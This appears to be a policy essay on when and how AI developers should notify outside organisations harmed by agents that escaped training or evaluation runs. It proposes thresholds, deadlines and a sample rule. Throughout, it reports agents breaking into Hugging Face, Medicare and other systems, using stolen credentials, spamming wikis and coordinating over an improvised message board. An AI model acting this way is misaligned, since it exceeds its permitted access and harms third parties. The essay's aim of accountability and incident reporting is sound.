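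The Accord has had some practical effect. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, which it said supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
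- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.

None of these tasks includes checking whether OpenAI has found and told every affected party. The evaluators might still come across one that OpenAI missed, because they can get access to monitoring systems and, for Apollo, records of flagged behaviour. ITPro does not report whether the evaluators could warn the affected organisation themselves.

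The Accord creates no legal duty, but a company that publicly said it had met its commitments when it had not might still face a claim under consumer-protection law.

### Would companies promise less?

If regulators punish companies for breaking voluntary promises, companies may make fewer of them. Google, Meta and Moonshot AI have no known rule on notifying third parties, so nobody can accuse them of breaking one. Developers already word some commitments defensively. For example, OpenAI wrote that its policy on software flaws gives no one any rights.

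The California case supports this objection only in part. If OpenAI had promised nothing about its testing, it would have been safer from the deception claim but not from the nuisance claim. Companies also benefit from their promises, because customers want reassurance. In reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI cited its published reports and its notices, and a company with neither would have less to offer in its defence.

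Enforcement may do more damage by discouraging companies from looking for incidents. The figure of more than 80 comes from OpenAI itself, and a developer that had never reviewed its old runs would probably have had fewer incidents to admit. A state can demand records of the incidents a company has found. It could also demand the raw logs, but few regulators could search 50 petabytes for incidents the company had missed.

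Supporters of regulation can reply that only a legal duty to notify would bind companies that have promised nothing. Such a duty could also require companies to look for incidents, but it would be harder to enforce against a developer abroad, such as Moonshot AI.

A legal minimum would be the most dependable solution, but other measures would also help. A court order or settlement could impose a deadline, though only on one company. Governments and large customers could refuse to buy from developers that do not commit to notifying affected third parties, and regulators could be more lenient about incidents that a company finds and reports promptly, but buyers and regulators may choose not to act.

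A legal minimum would not stop companies from withdrawing promises that go beyond it, and it would achieve little if legislators set it too low. California's SB 53 already requires incident reports, but its definition of an incident may exclude the Hugging Face attack.

Congress has not set minimum requirements for notices. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill has not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic support it. Reuters describes a proposal to make developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits. An auditor might discover that a developer had failed to notify somebody, but the developer would not have to send the notice unless a separate legal duty required it.

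## How sure should a developer be before it sends a notice, and what should the notice say?

In October 2026, about three weeks after Australia revealed the Medicare break-in, governments began pressing developers for faster notices. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency* reports that on 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said his country and others had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other companies for "full transparency immediately" when something happened.

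Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied two days later that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident that we've identified something", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

Shanmugam and Lehane both said "immediately", but Shanmugam was counting from the incident and Lehane from the moment OpenAI is confident. In the Medicare case, those moments were up to 54 days apart. Shanmugam accepted that companies can share only what they know, so in practice the two disagree about the period between when a developer first suspects an incident and when it is confident.

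### Confident of what?

OpenAI's written criterion covers cases in which its models "may have" bypassed a security control or impaired a service. This is compatible with Lehane's seemingly higher bar if OpenAI only has to be confident that its agent did something that may have bypassed a control. OpenAI can often establish that from its own logs.

The Straits Times paraphrased Lehane as saying that OpenAI will write once it is confident an incident has occurred, which suggests a stricter test. Under that test, OpenAI would have to establish that the agent got in, which may require the other organisation's records, and the words "may have" would add nothing to the criterion. Lehane's own words fit either reading. Nine days earlier, Jason Kwon promised the Australian parliament that OpenAI would notify affected parties before it fully understood what had happened, which fits the looser reading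 better.

### The case for writing early

Some steps a recipient can take lose their value within days or even hours. These include changing a stolen password before anyone else uses it, saving server logs before they are automatically deleted, and looking for files the agent left behind while there is still a record of where they came from. The recipient can do all of this before the developer knows why the agent broke in or exactly what it read.

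An early notice also helps the developer, because the recipient can often supply missing facts, such as what a garbled reply from its database contained.

### The case for waiting

A mistaken warning can cause harm. A small company might take its website offline, pay a security consultant and alarm its customers when an agent had only reached an error page. The developer might also send the warning to the wrong company, revealing another company's security weakness.

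An outage is harder to attribute to a model than a login is. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) relays an account by Selena Deckelmann, head of product and technology at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. She said that agents linked to OpenAI made millions of automated queries to Wikimedia's sites, which may have led to an outage in May. But in 2025 the foundation had found that bots produced 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. If OpenAI had told the foundation in May that its agents caused the outage, it might have been wrong, and the foundation's engineers might have stopped looking for another cause.

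This is a reason to word the notice carefully rather than withhold it. OpenAI could have reported how many queries its agents sent, and when, without claiming that the queries caused the outage.

Large numbers of trivial notices would also do harm, because many recipients would stop reading them. Shanmugam asked for speed, but he also said in The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026) that information has to be "of a certain quality". Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does.

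How sure a developer should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent really affected the recipient, *B* the benefit of an early warning if it did, and *C* the cost of a false alarm if it did not. A warning is worth sending when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the recipient would spend five hours checking a false alarm about a stolen administrator password, while a justified warning would save 95 hours of repairs. The developer should then send a notice if the probability that the warning is justified is above 5% (5 ÷ (5 + 95)). For a few stray edits on a wiki, a false alarm might waste an hour and a justified warning might save an hour, so the threshold would be 50%.

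The hours are invented, but they show why one level of confidence cannot suit every case. The formula leaves out the developer's embarrassment and legal risk. A developer choosing its own threshold would be tempted to include them, which is a good reason for somebody else to set it.

### A short warning, then a full account

A developer can avoid much of the trade-off by first sending a short warning with the facts the recipient needs to act, then sending a full account once it has investigated.

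OpenAI informed the public about the Hugging Face incident in a similar way. On 21 July it published a statement promising a technical report. On 29 July it added an update saying that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check its understanding of what the models had done. It published the report in August. The July statement was wrong about why the agents had broken in, but it correctly identified whose agents they were. A developer can leave the motive out of an early warning to an affected party.

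The idea of preparing a staged response predates these incidents. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which developers define triggers in advance, rank incidents by impact and urgency, and follow a prepared plan. The framework was designed for models already in public use, and developers coordinate with regulators and industry partners in severe cases. A similar plan for training and testing would also have to cover the owners of systems that an agent might reach by accident.

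Sending an early warning and then a full account also has drawbacks. More of the early warnings will be mistaken, and a developer may never send the full account. A rule can address these problems by setting a deadline for the full account and requiring the developer to withdraw a mistaken warning in writing. The rule still has to specify how much evidence justifies the early warning.

### When should the clock start?

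If the deadline for a notice runs from when the developer confirms an incident, the developer can delay the notice by not confirming it. But counting from the first sign of trouble may be too early. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. That may have been a poor decision, but the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away, so OpenAI had no break-in there to report.

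A better starting point for the notice deadline is when an alert links an agent to an identifiable outside system and gives some reason to suspect harm. Time should count from then even if nobody has read the alert, because otherwise an understaffed team could delay notices indefinitely.

Reviews of old logs need a different rule, because a first automated pass can flag millions of harmless transcripts, as Anthropic's did. The time limit for sending a notice could start when a closer review finds that harm is plausible. The developer would also have to review the worst cases first. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the company ranks cases by the type and severity of the impact on the third party (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). That order is sensible, but without deadlines an affected party can't tell how long it will wait.

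### Reaching someone who will believe it

An email announcing that an AI company's model has broken into your server looks a lot like a scam. If developers send many such emails, criminals will imitate them. A genuine notice should therefore never ask for a password or require the recipient to open an attachment. It should include a case number that the recipient can check by calling a phone number listed on the developer's website.

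The developer should address the notice to whoever handles security at the organisation, by name if possible, and call if nobody replies. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in sat unread in a general inbox for more than a day. If an agent entered one customer's account on a platform, both the customer and the platform need to know. If the developer cannot find the owner of an affected system, it can ask the hosting company or the national computer emergency team to pass the message on.

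According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*, OpenAI says it gives notified organisations technical information to support their own investigations. A rule should specify what this information includes, because a recipient that has never had a break-in may not know what to ask for. The most useful details are the times the agent was active, the network addresses it used, the accounts it entered, the data it copied and any files it left behind. The notice should also separate what the developer saw in its logs from what it infers.

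### An illustrative criterion

The draft below only illustrates how these parts could fit together. No developer or government has adopted it, and the time limits are debatable.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent run by the developer, or by a tester on its behalf: (a) entered a restricted area or used somebody's credentials without permission; (b) slowed or interrupted a service; (c) changed content or left material that somebody may have to remove; or (d) tried to get past a security control and failed |
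| Confidence | For (a), reasonable suspicion. For (b), heavy agent traffic at the same time as slow replies or errors. For (c) and (d), a record of the change or attempt |
| Deadline for the warning | 24 hours for (a), 72 hours for (b), seven days for (c), and a monthly summary for (d). 24 hours for anything still going on |
| Start of the clock | When an alert links the agent to an outside system and a trigger is plausible, whether or not anyone has read the alert. For old logs, when a closer review finds a trigger plausible |
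| Recipient and channel | The organisation's security contact, plus the account holder if the agent entered an account. A phone call if nobody confirms receipt within a day, then the host or national emergency team |
| Content | Times, addresses, accounts, data read or copied, files left behind, whether the agent has stopped, how sure the developer is of each point, and a person to contact |
| Later updates | A full account within 30 days, or a progress report if the investigation is unfinished. Corrections within 24 hours. A written withdrawal if the warning was mistaken |
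| Publication | An anonymous public account within 30 days of the warning, unless an unrepaired flaw makes this dangerous. The affected party decides whether the developer names it |
| Exceptions | The police or a national cybersecurity authority may request a delay in writing, for up to 14 days at a time. An unfinished investigation or fear of a lawsuit is no reason for delay |

The triggers describe events and avoid the term "security incident" because developers can disagree about what counts as one. OpenAI did not consider the German wiki case a security incident, but that classification probably matters little to the owner of a website full of strange messages.

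The 24-hour limit for break-ins is strict, but European law already requires operators of essential services to give an early warning within that time. The seven-day limit for edits allows for the developer's workload, and some website owners would reasonably find it too long.

### Three invented cases

An agent finds a password in a public code repository and uses it to enter a dental practice's booking system. A monitoring tool raises an alert at 2 pm on Monday. The logs show that the agent requested a list of patients, but only the first line of the reply was saved.

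A developer that waited until it was confident about whether the agent had read patient data could spend weeks on this case. Under the draft, it must warn the practice and the company that runs the booking system by 2 pm on Tuesday. The warning identifies the account and the exposed password, gives the time of the login, and says that the agent may have read patient records. The practice changes the password and learns from the booking company that the page displayed 40 names. The developer does not have to decide whether logging in with a valid password bypasses a security control, because using somebody's credentials without permission is enough to require a notice.

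A group of agents sends 200,000 searches to a regional library's public online catalogue in one hour. Response times rise from under a second to nine seconds, and for ten minutes the site returns only errors. The developer cannot see who else was using the catalogue.

The agents' searches came close enough to the outage that the developer should warn the library within 72 hours. The warning should state how many searches the agents sent, when they sent them and how the site responded, without claiming that the searches caused the outage. If the library then found that another company's bot had sent twice as many requests in the same hour, an apology for causing the outage would have been wrong, but the warning would still have been justified because the agents added to the load.

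If the agents had spread the same searches over a week, they would have made about one every three seconds. If the replies had also been normal throughout, the draft would not require a notice.

**An edited wiki page.** If an agent adds a test sentence to a wiki about steam trains and deletes it a minute later, the draft requires no notice, because the page's history records both changes and nobody has to clean anything up. Infostart reports that Wikimedia found a similar case on Wikipedia, where agents made unauthorised test edits that never became publicly visible. The agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. Under the draft, the developer would report that attempt in a monthly summary.

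Suppose other agents then start posting lists of links on the steam train wiki every day. Somebody will have to remove them, and because the activity is continuing, the developer has 24 hours to send a warning. Even a seven-day limit could have helped in the real German case. According to a timeline by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agents began posting links on the German wiki on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up on 2 June, and about 13,000 edits were made in the week starting 16 June. If OpenAI had noticed the first links on the day they appeared, a seven-day limit would have required a notice by 31 May, more than two weeks before those edits began.

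Someone was also evidently looking after the wiki, even though the wiki was dormant. A developer should at least try to find such a person before concluding that there is nobody to tell.

### Who decides whether to name the affected party?

In September OpenAI reserved the right to decide whether to name affected organisations, but Lehane said in October that the organisations themselves decide. If an organisation does not want to be named, OpenAI still describes the problem and its response in general terms on its website, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI支持透明通报AI安全事故 具体时限由各国制定*.

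The affected organisation should usually decide whether it is named publicly, because it bears the consequences of publicity. It also has more reason to cooperate with the developer if it knows that doing so will not put it in the news. But its wish for privacy should not keep its customers from learning that their data is at risk. Public agencies have a weaker claim to anonymity than private companies, since citizens have an interest in knowing how well the government protects its systems.

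The developer has its own reasons to stay silent, and some affected organisations are also its customers. It should not ask an organisation for confidentiality in return for technical help, because the organisation might then be unable to warn others.

Readers can sometimes identify the victim even when a report leaves out its name. The description "a national health insurer's statistics portal", for example, fits very few organisations. The developer could say only "a government website", but the operators of similar portals would then learn little from the report.

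Other organisations at risk mostly need to know what to look for. The developer can publish the kind of service affected, the dates, the network addresses its agents used and the text they left behind. Website owners could then search their own pages for that text, as outside investigators did with text from the German wiki. If the agents used a flaw in a product, its maker can warn customers through the usual process for software flaws.

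National cybersecurity teams can pass on such warnings. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), an alert of 31 July, told Thai organisations that the models had entered Hugging Face and customer environments on other AI infrastructure services. The alert was useful as general news, but the organisations would have needed details such as network addresses to check whether the models had reached them too.

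A developer can also name the platform but not the customer. OpenAI's August report did this after agents took over a customer's application on Modal, which gave Modal's other customers a reason to check their own accounts. If the platform's own systems were unharmed, as Modal's were, the report should make that clear, because naming the platform can be unfair to it.

### Proposals for common standards

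OpenAI is setting up a working group of independent Australian experts to recommend improvements to incident notices and to the protection of government systems. The group should report by the end of 2026, according to SMARTmania, a Czech technology website. It could propose the deadline for notices that OpenAI has so far declined to set. Because OpenAI is creating the group, outsiders will want to know who chose its members and whether the group will publish its advice.

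The Australian government is working on its own rules. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case but did not release the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this does not create a duty or set a start date.

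Australia's national AI standards, due by the end of the year, may be more specific. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Prime Minister Albanese expects them to set out how developers must give notice of incidents, though the time limit is still unclear. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to wait until every fact is certain.

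UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that the proposed duty is to notify the government. In the Medicare case the government was also the victim, so one notice could have both met the duty and informed the victim. But if an agent broke into an Australian dental practice's systems, the developer could meet such a duty without telling the dentist, so the new standards would need to require a separate notice to private victims.

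An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert could decide when the evidence was strong enough for a notice without worrying about the company's reputation. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and CNA reports that Anthropic would also welcome a law.

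According to The Indian Express, OpenAI used its September framework for public reports to call for shared standards on which cases of misalignment developers should disclose and what their reports should contain. Lehane went further in October, calling for laws or regulations that eventually lead to international standards, with each government setting its own deadline. Different deadlines need not be a serious problem, because a developer could apply the shortest one everywhere. It would be harder to reconcile different ideas about how much to investigate before sending a notice, unless the standard called for both an early warning and a full account.

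On 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an AI incident reporting pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and ways to share information securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he compared the pilot to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. The pilot is mainly meant to help countries learn from one another's incidents, but common categories would also make it easier to write a common rule for when developers should send notices.

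Developers could partly build on two earlier schemes. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, meant mainly to help governments compare them. A month later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Even with both schemes in place, the developer would still need to write to affected outsiders, such as a wiki moderator or a dentist.
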